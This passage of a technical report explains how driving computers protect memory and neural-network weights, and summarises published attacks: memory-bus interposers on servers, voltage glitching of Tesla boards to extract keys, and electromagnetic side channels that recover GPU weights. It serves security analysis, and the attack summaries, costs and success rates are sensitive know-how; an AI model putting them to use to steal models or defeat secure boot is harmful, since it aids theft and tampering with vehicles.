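Here P is the plain data, C is the encrypted data (the ciphertext), and ⊕ is XOR, the bit-flipping operation used by the toy cipher in the first section. The same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses, but because nothing in the formula changes over time, it always gives the same ciphertext at the same address.

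Counter mode adds a version number, which the chip increases every time it writes to that address. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, give the formula:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address ‖ version)

The cipher encrypts the address and version rather than the data, producing a string of random-looking bits called a pad. The chip then XORs the data with the pad. For example, if the data is 0001 and the pad for version 7 is 1010, the ciphertext is 1011. If the chip writes 0001 again as version 8, and the new pad is 0111, the ciphertext changes to 0110. The chip can also compute the pad while it waits for the data to arrive from DRAM, which hides much of the delay.

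A version number must never repeat at an address while the key stays the same. If it did, an observer could XOR the two ciphertexts, which would cancel out the pads and leave the XOR of the two pieces of data.

Imagine a memory of four blocks. Blocks 0 and 1 each hold a weight of 7. Block 2 records whether the network sees a pedestrian (1 for yes), and block 3 holds the target speed. The car loads the weights once and rewrites the other two blocks after every camera frame. Someone watching the wires sees codes like these, which are invented and much shorter than real ones:

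| Block | Data after frames 1, 2 and 3 | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext with counter mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: weight | 7, 7, 7 | A4, A4, A4 | 9C, 9C, 9C |
| 1: weight | 7, 7, 7 | 2F, 2F, 2F | E1, E1, E1 |
| 2: pedestrian | 0, 1, 0 | 5D, C8, 5D | 3B, 70, B6 |
| 3: target speed | 50, 50, 50 | 1E, 1E, 1E | 88, 0A, D3 |

Neither method reveals that the two weights are equal. But with AES-XTS, block 2 goes back to 5D after the third frame, so the observer knows that it holds the same value as after the first. If a friend steps in front of the car and C8 appears, the observer can read block 2 from then on without the key. In counter mode, the observer learns from the same experiment only that the car rewrote the block.

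The choice of encryption method makes little difference for the weights. The car writes them once per drive, so their version numbers don't change during the drive, and with either method the ciphertext is the same at every reading. An observer can record all of it but still has to work out the weights it encrypts. One way is to get the chip to encrypt guesses at the same address, building a dictionary of ciphertexts to compare with the recorded ones.

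That works for a block with two possible values, but a block of weights has far more. At 4 bits per weight, a 128-bit block holds 32 weights. Even if an attacker could narrow each weight to two candidates, the block would have 2³², or about four billion, possible contents. The eight billion weights in Alpamayo 1.5's language part would fill 250 million blocks, and each block would need a separate dictionary because it has its own address.

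Both methods also leave memory addresses visible. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues broke the secrecy of a server's enclave by watching which addresses it read. They could see a request only when the data was not already in the processor's cache. A driving network is much too large for the cache, so nearly all reads of its weights would be visible on the memory bus. The order and length of these reads could reveal how many layers the network has and how large each one is.

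### Detecting changes and old data

An attacker who can write to the wires can also alter the encrypted weights. With AES-XTS, a changed block decrypts to noise, which the GPU then uses as weights. Counter mode gives the attacker finer control, since flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data, as in the toy cipher. Copying a block to another address produces noise under either method, because both use the address in the calculation.

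Replaying an old block at its old address is more effective. In the toy memory, the attacker records 5D after the first frame, when the road is empty. After the second frame, when the network has detected the pedestrian, the attacker replaces C8 with the old 5D. The chip decrypts 5D to a valid 0. AES-XTS therefore provides secrecy without integrity or freshness. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for secure computing inside memory chips, also notes this.

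The usual way to detect changes is to store a message authentication code (MAC) with every block:

t = MAC(K, address ‖ C)

The chip computes the tag t when it writes the block and checks it when it reads the block back. This stops forgery but not replay, as with camera frames. After the first frame, the DRAM holds 5D and its tag t₁. If the attacker later restores both, the chip recomputes the tag from 5D, gets t₁, and accepts the block.

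Including the version number n in the tag helps only if the chip knows which version is current:

t = MAC(K, address ‖ n ‖ C)

If the DRAM also holds the version number n, the attacker can restore the old n along with everything else. The chip's own memory is far too small to hold every version number. Processors usually read memory in 64-byte blocks, so Thor's 64 GB contains about a billion blocks. At eight bytes each, their version numbers would take up 8 GB.

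A hash tree reduces these numbers to one. For the four-block memory, with H as the hash function and n₀ to n₃ as the version numbers, the chip computes:

h₀₁ = H(n₀ ‖ n₁)

h₂₃ = H(n₂ ‖ n₃)

root = H(h₀₁ ‖ h₂₃)

Only the root has to stay on the chip. Suppose the attacker puts back the old block 2, its old tag and the old n₂. The chip hashes n₂ with n₃ and gets a value that differs from the stored h₂₃. The attacker can put back the old h₂₃ as well, but then the chip combines it with h₀₁ and gets a result that differs from the root. The attacker cannot change the root, so the chip detects the replay even if the attacker restores the entire DRAM to an earlier state.

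This tree differs from the one in flash storage because the data in memory keeps changing. A carmaker can sign the root for a read-only filesystem once, at headquarters. Every write to DRAM changes a version number, so the chip has to compute a new root each time and store it where no probe can reach. With eight branches per node, a tree over a billion version numbers has ten levels, and the extra memory traffic takes time and energy.

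Weights are easier to protect than most data because the car loads them all at once and then only reads them, so a single version number on the chip can cover the whole network. Xuan and colleagues describe several accelerator designs that use the predictable order of a network's calculations to avoid storing version numbers in DRAM. Camera frames and intermediate results change constantly, but the accelerator also writes them in a known order.

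All these designs assume that the attacker is outside the chip. Xuan and colleagues assume the attacker can read, change and replay anything on the wires, but they exclude electromagnetic leakage and treat everything inside the accelerator as safe.

### NVIDIA's memory encryption

The SoCs on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Thor boards encrypt DRAM with 128-bit AES-XTS, which NVIDIA says is meant to stop hardware snooping. By default, both boards encrypt all of the DRAM, including the ordinary region that would hold a neural network's weights. Orin gained this feature with a software release in January 2023. The start-up program Microboot 1 turns the encryption on before the operating system loads. NVIDIA expects little effect on speed.

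The encryption setting is in the configuration table that Microboot 1 reads. A manufacturer could leave encryption off by mistake, and an attacker who could rewrite the table could turn it off, so secure boot has to protect the table.

NVIDIA's page does not mention a MAC, version numbers or a hash tree. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) confirms that, by default, Orin and Thor encrypt DRAM but do not protect its integrity.

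The documentation for cars is less clear. NVIDIA's feature list for DriveOS 7.0, which covers the automotive version of Thor, and the December 2025 specification of the DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit don't mention DRAM encryption or a MAC for memory. The automotive and robotics documents use the same code for the chip, T264, so both versions probably have the encryption circuits. A carmaker would have to ask NVIDIA or take measurements to find out whether DriveOS turns them on by default.

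The automotive list does cover accidental memory errors in detail. DriveOS corrects flipped bits with error-correcting code (ECC), stops using memory pages that have failed, and can search the DRAM for errors in the background. It also encrypts and authenticates its record of the bad pages. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*, written for earlier automotive boards, says that ECC can also detect errors in the address bits. Although ECC is a safety feature, it might therefore catch a crude attempt to redirect a memory request, but not one by an attacker who also forges the check bits.

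### Three attacks on servers

In 2025 researchers showed that exploiting these gaps takes little equipment. They used an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a memory module and its socket, to attack servers running Intel's SGX enclaves and the confidential virtual machines that Intel sells as TDX and AMD sells as SEV-SNP. In all three cases, the processor encrypts its DRAM without MACs or version numbers.

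WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. The researchers had the server encrypt values they knew, recorded the ciphertexts, and built a dictionary like the one for block 2 in the toy memory. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight*, they used it to recover the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. With that key, they could produce valid reports for software running outside any enclave.

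Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, attacks the memory with an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in the DRAM. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts up and checks its memory, then begins redirecting requests. The researchers captured ciphertext from someone else's enclave and replayed it into one they controlled, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD's machines, they replayed the encrypted record of a genuine virtual machine's start-up, so that the processor issued a valid attestation for an altered one. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

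In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the dictionary method to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. They also passed off the attestation of another computer's NVIDIA GPU as their own. They watched the memory bus using second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

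| | What it exploited | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext | About $1,000 | The memory socket, and software that makes the server encrypt known values |
| Battering RAM | No integrity or freshness | Under $50 | The memory socket, briefly, and an enclave or virtual machine of the attacker's own |
| TEE.fail | Same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext | Under $1,000 | The memory socket, and an altered operating system kernel |

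The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers see WireTap mainly as an attack on secrecy and Battering RAM mainly as an attack on integrity. A MAC would not have stopped WireTap or TEE.fail, because both only read the memory, but counter mode would have made their ciphertext dictionaries useless. A hash tree would have stopped Battering RAM.

Intel (2025) replied that such attacks are outside the scope of AES-XTS, which gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It said it had stated these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel does offer an optional integrity mode on some newer server processors, which it recommends against attacks like Battering RAM. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that three more recent generations of its processors were affected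 and that the company's position had not changed. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also declined to provide a fix.

Intel's reply is accurate about AES-XTS, but confidential computing is meant to keep out whoever runs the machine, and that person can open the case. Schneier makes the same objection.

Intel's earlier enclaves, which ran on personal computers, used stronger encryption that could turn the same data into different ciphertexts. But they supported at most 512 MB of protected memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel gave up the stronger guarantees to support 1 TB on servers. Thor has 64 GB of memory, 128 times the old limit, so NVIDIA faced much the same choice.

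### Memory soldered to the board

Thor uses LPDDR5X memory, which manufacturers normally solder to the board, so an attacker cannot lift out a module and slip an interposer underneath. They would have to remove a memory chip and fit a circuit under it, or attach wires to connections that carry billions of signals a second. Schneier says TEE.fail takes three minutes on a server. A thief in a car park could not carry out an equivalent attack on a driving computer that quickly, but a competitor with a laboratory and several spare boards could probably manage the attack.

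TEE.fail and WireTap also require control over software. A server's operator can install any operating system, and Chuang and colleagues modified theirs to move the data they wanted into the memory module they were monitoring. A car with working secure boot will not start a modified operating system. An attacker who gets past secure boot does not need an interposer to steal the network, because on Thor the operating system can read the memory the network runs in.

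AES-XTS therefore keeps the weights reasonably secret from someone who can only tap the memory wires, although they might still learn the network's structure. Keys are more exposed. A signing key is short, and the processor uses it in calculations that go through a small set of possible values, so a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values works much better against it than against the weights. A trusted application's keys may cross the memory wires, since TrustZone's secure world is in the same DRAM with the same kind of encryption, but a key that stays inside a security module never does.

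If someone manages to fit an active interposer despite the soldering, the car cannot use Thor's documented encryption to detect that a block is old. The third premise of the safety argument, that cryptography prevents or reveals tampering, therefore does not hold for DRAM protected this way.

This adds little danger from someone who wants to cause a crash, because a person with enough time alone with the car to rework its driving computer could damage the brakes instead. A more likely user is an owner who buys a board from a workshop with an interposer already fitted, which replays an old block of memory to make an expired driving feature look paid for. Neither the workshop nor the owner would want a crash, but the car would be driving on an untested mixture of old and new data.

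After TEE.fail, some data centre services began to check that a machine is in a secure building before trusting its attestation, as Chuang and colleagues report. This remedy doesn't suit a privately owned car, which is parked overnight in the street or in the garage of its owner, who may be the attacker. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption in its existing processors with new microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can still replace after a sale. If the same is true of driving computers, a car sold without memory integrity cannot gain it later through an update.

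## How Tesla's driving computer encrypts its weights, and what researchers extracted

Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving networks separately from the rest of the car's storage, and its SoC decrypts them only in memory reserved for the neural accelerator. On NVIDIA's Thor, by contrast, the main operating system can read the memory where the network runs. *Glitching AP4* describes Tesla's design in detail. Kühnapfel, Werling and two colleagues learned how the design works by breaking into it. Three of the four are from the Technical University of Berlin, and the other is independent. Their slides from RuhrSec, a security conference in Bochum, are undated, but they most likely gave the talk at the 2025 meeting, scheduled for 20 and 21 February.

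### A chip with its own security module

The group studied Hardware 4, the driving computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. The board has two identical SoCs, which Tesla developed from Samsung's Exynos chips. Each SoC has a three-core neural accelerator and 20 processor cores for the main operating system, a version of Linux. It also has several smaller processors, including a security module that holds the keys and a safety processor that manages the storage encryption and the weights.

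When the car starts, read-only code in the security module loads Tesla's root certificate, which contains a public key, from a small flash chip. It hashes the certificate and compares the result with a value fixed in the SoC. If they match, the module uses the root certificate to check an issuing authority's certificate, that certificate to check a signing key, and the signing key to check its own start-up software. This software then checks the programs for the safety processor and the main cores, including Linux.

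Thor's secure boot works on the same principle. Tesla's extra certificates let engineers sign everyday releases with a lesser key while the root's private key stays locked away. The flash chip also holds a revocation list, so Tesla can retire a stolen signing key. All the signatures use elliptic curves, so they are not quantum-resistant.

All later checks depend on that one hash comparison. If the SoC accepts an attacker's root certificate, the attacker can sign all the other software with matching keys, and those checks will pass.

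### One root key and many working keys

The SoC has a root key in one-time programmable memory. The security module does not encrypt files with this key directly. It derives working keys from it, for example with this formula:

working key = HMAC(root key, seed)

HMAC is a MAC built from a hash function. The seed is a number that can be stored in ordinary flash because it is useless without the root key. Different seeds give unrelated working keys, and nobody can calculate the root key from a working key.

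One working key, the board key, identifies the car to Tesla's servers. To prove the car's identity, Linux sends a request to the safety processor, which forwards it to the security module. The module derives the board key from its seed, signs the request and returns the signature but not the key.

The car's main storage has its own encryption key. A circuit called the flash memory protector sits between the processor cores and the storage chip, encrypting what the cores write and decrypting what they read. During setup, the safety processor generates a random seed, and the security module derives the storage key from it. The SoC keeps this key in a one-time memory slot, from which the cryptographic circuit can load it at later starts. The safety processor then deletes the seed, so nobody can derive the key again without recovering the seed. Tesla's older boards left their flash storage unencrypted.

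### How the weights reach the neural accelerator

Tesla encrypts the driving weights with another key, the weight key, and sends this key to each car in a package that only that car can open. Tesla can therefore encrypt many gigabytes of weights once for the whole fleet and prepare only a small package for each car.

The package relies on a method that lets two computers agree on a secret even if someone is listening. A toy version uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the car's private number is 6. The car computes 5⁶ = 15,625, and the remainder, 8, is its public key. The server picks a one-time private number, say 5, computes 5⁵ = 3,125, and sends the car the remainder, 20. The server then raises the car's 8 to the power of 5 and gets a remainder of 16. The car raises the server's 20 to the power of 6 and also gets 16, so both can use 16 as a key. An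 eavesdropper who sees only 8 and 20 has to work out one of the private numbers, which is easy here but impractical at real sizes. Tesla's version uses elliptic curves instead of powers.

According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, the weights then reach the accelerator as follows:

1. The car requests the weight key from Tesla's servers.
2. The server encrypts the weight key with the shared secret, adds a MAC, and signs the package.
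3. The safety processor checks the signature with a Tesla public key in its firmware. The security module's cryptographic circuit computes the shared secret, and the safety processor uses it to decrypt the weight key.
4. The SoC encrypts the weight key again, this time with an AES key of its own, and saves it in flash with a new MAC. The car can then start without contacting the server.
5. When the driving software asks for the weights, the safety processor recovers the weight key, loads the encrypted weights into the accelerator's secure memory and decrypts them there.

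Unlike Thor, this scheme prevents a remote intruder who takes over Linux from reading the decrypted network. But the signature in step 3 covers only the package containing the key, not the weights themselves, and the slides don't explain how the car would detect altered weights. The scheme also places the decrypted weight key in the safety processor's memory, where any software running on that processor can read it.

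### Fault injection on three generations of chip

Researchers at TU Berlin had been attacking driving chips for several years with voltage glitching, a kind of fault injection that briefly lowers a processor's supply voltage. This can make the processor skip an instruction. If it skips the one that rejects a bad certificate, it continues as if the certificate were good.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip in Tesla's earlier driving computers. The researchers worked on a developer's module rather than a Tesla board, with physical access and cheap equipment. Their voltage glitch re-enabled a hidden start-up program that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses before it ships the chip. They used this program to run their own code with the highest privileges and copy the protected read-only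 memory, including keys that decrypt later start-up software.

NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed the result. Years before Thor went on sale, it told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. Firmware patches could not easily prevent the attack on chips that customers already had. In December 2025, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, described another break of the same chip. The work began with an augmented-reality headset and ended with some of Tesla's older driving computers.

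By then Tesla had switched to its own chips, starting with the Hardware 3 computer in 2019. The TU Berlin group presented an attack on that computer on 27 December 2023, which the Chaos Computer Club announced in *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023). The researchers used a board from a scrapped car and tools worth about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Keysight's *Hacking Tesla with Fault Injection* (2024) reports that they needed several months to get the fault injection to work. The board then started a recovery version of Linux that let them log in with full control. They copied software, users' data and the board key, but encryption protected some of the data.

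Keysight sells equipment for such tests, so it has a reason to say that carmakers need more of them. Still, it says specifically that the method was the most basic kind of fault injection, that any professional hardware laboratory should be able to repeat it, and that Tesla's chip had no protection against it.

Almost the same attack also worked on Hardware 4, where Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new countermeasures. The SoC accepted a root certificate they had made. The attack succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts on a single chip, or about one in 206. Other chips of the same type may be easier or harder to disturb.

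One in 206 sounds like a low rate, but the group could make about 33 attempts a second, so on average they succeeded every six seconds. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/206, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − 1/206)ⁿ

For n = 1,000, this is over 99 percent, and a thousand attempts take half a minute. If an attempt fails, the computer restarts and the attacker can simply try again.

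A designer could make the SoC check the certificate twice, at unrelated moments. If the attacker needs two independent successes in the same start, the odds fall to about one in 42,000, and the wait at the same speed is 21 minutes. A third check would raise the wait to three days. Pausing after each failed start is easier to add than a third check and helps more. With two checks and a one-minute pause, the average wait is about a month. But the owner would also have to wait out the pause when the car failed to start for a reason unrelated to an attack.

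### What fell and what held

The attack gave the researchers control of the security module's own software, and of everything that starts after it. They then listed which keys such an attacker could extract:

| Key | Purpose | Where an attacker could find it | Extractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the car to Tesla's servers | Security module's memory, while signing | Yes |
| Weight key | Decrypts the driving networks | Safety processor's memory | Yes |
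| Storage key | Encrypts the main storage | Security module's memory, during the first set-up | Uncertain |
| Root key and the SoC's own AES and HMAC keys | Protect or produce the other keys | Only in hardware key slots | Apparently not |

A key slot is a small store inside the cryptographic circuit. The processor can make the circuit load a key into the slot and encrypt data with it, but no instruction copies the key back out. Fault injection can make the processor run different code, which can read all the memory the processor can reach but not the slot, because the designers built no connection for reading it.

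The weight key was exposed because the safety processor decrypts it into its own memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using key slots wherever possible. Tesla could, for example, have the circuit decrypt the weight key straight into another slot. An attacker who controls the safety processor could still use the circuit to decrypt the weights, so the hardware would also have to prevent the circuit from writing the decrypted weights anywhere except the accelerator's memory.

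An attacker who starts their own Linux with the flash memory protector switched on can read the files without the storage key. Like Thor's memory encryption, the protector decrypts data for whatever software is running.

The root key's secrecy gives an individual car limited protection, because an attacker who controls the security module can use the circuit to derive working keys, which is why the board key leaks. The attacker has to derive them on that SoC, and cannot derive more on another computer after returning the board. The root key may also be vulnerable to side channels, which do not depend on reading memory. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines ten published attacks on car components and lists three that recovered a key by measuring leakage from the cryptographic calculation.

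A competitor needs to extract the weight key only once, from a scrapyard board, and can then keep it. Changing how a car drives is harder because the fault affects only one start. At the next start, the read-only code rejects the false certificate unless the attacker's equipment is there to repeat the fault. Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave an implant in the car to do this. According to Aussiedlerbote, the TU Berlin researchers told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that drivers need not worry, since an attacker would have to remove the computer and reinstall it with the equipment. An owner who wants to run unapproved software has time for this, but a stranger beside a parked car usually does not. Against physical attackers, Tesla's scheme therefore protects the integrity of other people's cars much better than it protects the secrecy of the weights.

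### Tesla's response and the rating of physical attacks

The researchers shared their Hardware 3 findings with Tesla, which had not responded publicly when the news report *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* appeared. Tesla had replied to the same group earlier in 2023, after they broke into its dashboard computer and switched on heated rear seats that the owner had not paid for. GBHackers' *Research Jailbreak Tesla’s Software-Locked Features Worth up to $15,000* quotes Werling, one of the researchers, as saying that Tesla told them the demonstration used old firmware and that newer versions accept this change only with Tesla's signature. Werling added that the group could still extract keys from cars with the latest update.

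An update can block one use of an attack without fixing the fault that allows it. The vulnerable check in the driving computer runs from read-only code, which Tesla can replace only in a new chip. In cars already on the road, Tesla could still limit the damage by changing the weight key with every release, or by blocking any board key that appears in two places at once.

Tesla was already selling Hardware 4 before the researchers presented their attack on Hardware 3, so the newer computer's missing countermeasures are little evidence of how the company reacted to them. The group has published no results on Tesla's driving chips after Hardware 4, so its work doesn't show whether a later design resists the same fault. In August 2025, *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025) extended the group's work to a whole connected electric car. According to Breier and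 Hou, the researchers compromised all three of the car's computing subsystems, two by voltage glitching and one with an electromagnetic pulse.

Carmakers may also underrate such attacks because of the way they assess risk. A United Nations regulation requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a vehicle can receive type approval. The industry standard for these assessments, ISO/SAE 21434, offers three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. Breier and Hou show that two of them give every attack that requires physical access the lowest rating, however well the chip is protected. Extracting a key shared by the whole fleet through an unlocked debug port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a tested secure chip.

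The third method rates an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. It can give the same electromagnetic attack on a start-up check any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone has already published the technique and whether the attacker owns the car. Publication matters because the first team may need months, while a later one can follow its description. Breier and Hou propose that a design should get no credit for resisting faults until somebody has tested it. By that rule, Tesla could not have counted its signature checks as an obstacle to fault injection.

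### Crash recordings behind the same encryption

In announcing their Hardware 3 talk, the TU Berlin researchers argued that Tesla's protection guards its software and networks from competitors but also keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. On the board from the scrapped car, they found a deleted video that the computer had not yet overwritten. They also confirmed that the computer has a hidden "Executive Mode", which according to Aussiedlerbote lets the car drive without manual intervention. Safety investigators would want to know about such a mode, and the researchers found it only by defeating the secure boot. In their slides on Hardware 4, they warn that the opportunity for independent analysis is closing.

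A carmaker can answer that its networks are expensive to develop, and that thieves will also get past any start-up check that lets investigators in. It can also cite the owner's privacy. The deleted video shows the driver of the scrapped car, who presumably never expected strangers to buy the computer and watch it. Encrypted storage should keep a computer's buyer from watching such video.

Investigators can get some data without breaking any encryption. Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of information such as speed and braking around a crash, but not camera images or what the driving network detected. US rules require carmakers that install a recorder to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale. A 2015 federal law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order. The European Union has required recorders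 in all new cars since July 2024.

Investigators mostly depend on the carmaker for a car's data. Courts and federal agencies can order it to hand over what it has, but they may be unable to tell whether it has found everything. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have certain data from the car's driving computer. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the computer. With stronger encryption, the plaintiffs might have had no way to check Tesla's claim. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly responsible for the crash.

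Tesla could release a crashed car's recordings without exposing the weights, because Hardware 4 already encrypts the weights with a key of their own, on top of the storage encryption. Tesla could sign a program that runs on the car's board and copies the recordings for the owner or a court. A court would also need evidence that nobody had altered the recordings. The car could sign each one as it saves it, but the board key would be a poor choice for this, because anyone who extracted it could also sign forged recordings.

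## Stealing a driving network, and whether theft makes driving less safe

A competitor who extracts Tesla's weight key can decrypt the driving network and copy it exactly. But model extraction (obtaining a working copy of a network without permission) does not always require a key. Encryption does not stop an attacker from measuring the chip while it computes, or from recording the car's decisions and training an imitation on them.

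### Three ways to copy a network

The simplest way to steal a driving network is to read its decrypted weights, either with a stolen key or by taking over the operating system. Encryption prevents this as long as the keys stay secret and the start-up checks work.

An attacker can steal the weights without any keys by measuring the GPU's electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Encrypting the flash storage and DRAM doesn't close this side channel, because the chip decrypts the weights before computing with them.

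An owner can also imitate the driving network by recording the road and the car's steering, then training another network to respond the same way. If the car makes a decision every 83 milliseconds, an hour of driving yields about 43,000 examples, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical. According to *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), online AI services can be defended by limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. Neither defence works for a car, because it has to make a decision every fraction of a second and noise in its steering would be dangerous. The imitation will probably drive worse than the original in rare situations that the owner never recorded.

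Mathematicians have also found ways to calculate a network's exact weights from its outputs. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods need high-precision arithmetic, typically with 64-bit numbers, and work only on fairly small, simple networks.

| Method | What the attacker gets | Does encryption block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading decrypted weights | An exact copy | Yes, while the keys and start-up checks hold |
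| Measuring side channels | Some of the weights, so far from the first layers only | No |
| Querying and imitating | A different network that behaves similarly | No |

### How a GPU leaks its weights

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) extracted weights from two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. They presented the attack at the USENIX Security conference that August. Earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered only a network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers).

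A layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The GPU cannot do this in one step, so it keeps a running total, called a partial sum, in a small store called a register. Each update flips some of the total's bits, and more flips tend to produce a stronger emission. If attackers know the input and the old total, they can work out how many bits each possible weight would flip and see which weight fits the measurements.

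For example, suppose the total is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the unknown weight is 1, 2 or 3. If the input is 1 and the weight is 2, the new total is 7, or 0111, so one bit flips. The table gives the number of flips for each combination:

| Input | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the emission is weak for input 1, stronger for input 2 and strongest for input 3, the weight is 2. Attackers could not have identified the weight from input 3 alone, because all three candidate weights flip the same number of bits for that input. Once attackers know this weight, they also know the new total and can go on to the next weight.

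In a real GPU, many other calculations run at the same time and drown out the signal, so the researchers had to repeat the measurement millions of times:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weight | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit whole number |
| Time to measure | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
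| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, which recognizes objects in images and has about five million weights, so the researchers recovered fewer than one in 500 of them. On the Orin Nano they stopped after one layer because, from the second layer on, each partial sum depends on four weights. An attacker would have to try about four billion combinations or find inputs that cancel out three of the four weights.

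Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture and has an identical board to practise on. Both assumptions are plausible. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU* (Yarom, Weissbart and colleagues, 2024) showed that 15 popular architectures can easily be told apart by the emissions of a Jetson Nano. A carmaker's own design would not be among them, but *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* (Sharma, 2025) reports an attack that reconstructed networks layer by layer on a proprietary Xilinx accelerator, including architectures it had not encountered before. TPUXtract, an attack that researchers at North Carolina State University published in late 2024, recovered the layer settings of networks on Google's Edge TPU accelerator, but not their weights.

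The attacker also has to know what inputs the network receives. In a car, this would mean feeding known images to the driving computer, which is harder if the computer accepts frames only from its own cameras.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. A carmaker can follow them in its own factory but not after it has sold the car.

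### How long a whole network would take

Extracting five million weights at five minutes each would take one machine about 48 years. The work is easy to divide, so 1,000 machines would finish in 17 days. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

Driving networks can be much larger. Extracting a billion weights would take one machine about 9,500 years, and extracting the ten billion in Alpamayo 1.5 would take 1,000 machines 95 years. But a thief may not need all the weights. Developers often adapt an open model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged, and *Kraken* points out that an attacker then has to extract only the extra ones. If a carmaker added ten million weights of its own to a public Alpamayo model, 1,000 machines could extract them in 35 days.

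*Kraken* also describes a faster attack on Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that large networks rely on to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On an Orin Nano, the researchers extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, and sometimes only about 10,000, because they combined data from the many moments when the GPU uses the same weight. They chose inputs that cancel out most of the other weights, a method that doesn't work on language models.

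The same researchers measured a much larger desktop GPU, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, from a metre away through glass while it ran a language model with a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and tried to find the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one test, and fifth and twelfth in two others. Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept without practical use yet, so thieves are unlikely to copy a driving network from a nearby car this way soon.

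All the estimates in years assume that the last weight is as easy to extract as the first. In November 2026 Qaiss and colleagues, who include several of BarraCUDA's researchers, showed that it is not. They simulated an ideal attacker who sees exactly how many bits flip, without any noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find the key of the AES cipher, but far more to copy a neural network:

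| Network | Layers | Recordings for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

For ResNet-18, computing for the 200,000-recording attempt alone cost over $5,000, and the attempt still failed in the second-to-last layer. For the small classifier, even 150,000 recordings did not reveal every weight exactly.

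Rounding is one cause. A calculator that keeps three digits gives 812 for both 812 + 0.3 and 812 + 0.4, so you can't tell from the answer which number was added. A GPU rounds its running totals in a similar way. The network's depth is another cause. An attacker tells weights apart by observing their effects on varied inputs, but a network gradually discards the differences between images as it processes them, so by the last layers many different images produce much the same numbers.

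Qaiss and colleagues then added noise to match the BarraCUDA measurements. With 12 million recordings, they recovered 34 percent of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0, and less than 2 percent in the second. BarraCUDA had targeted a network with random weights. When they also used random weights in the simulation, and supplied the true value of every earlier weight, they recovered 86 percent of the first layer. The figure of 48 years therefore greatly understates the difficulty of stealing a trained network.

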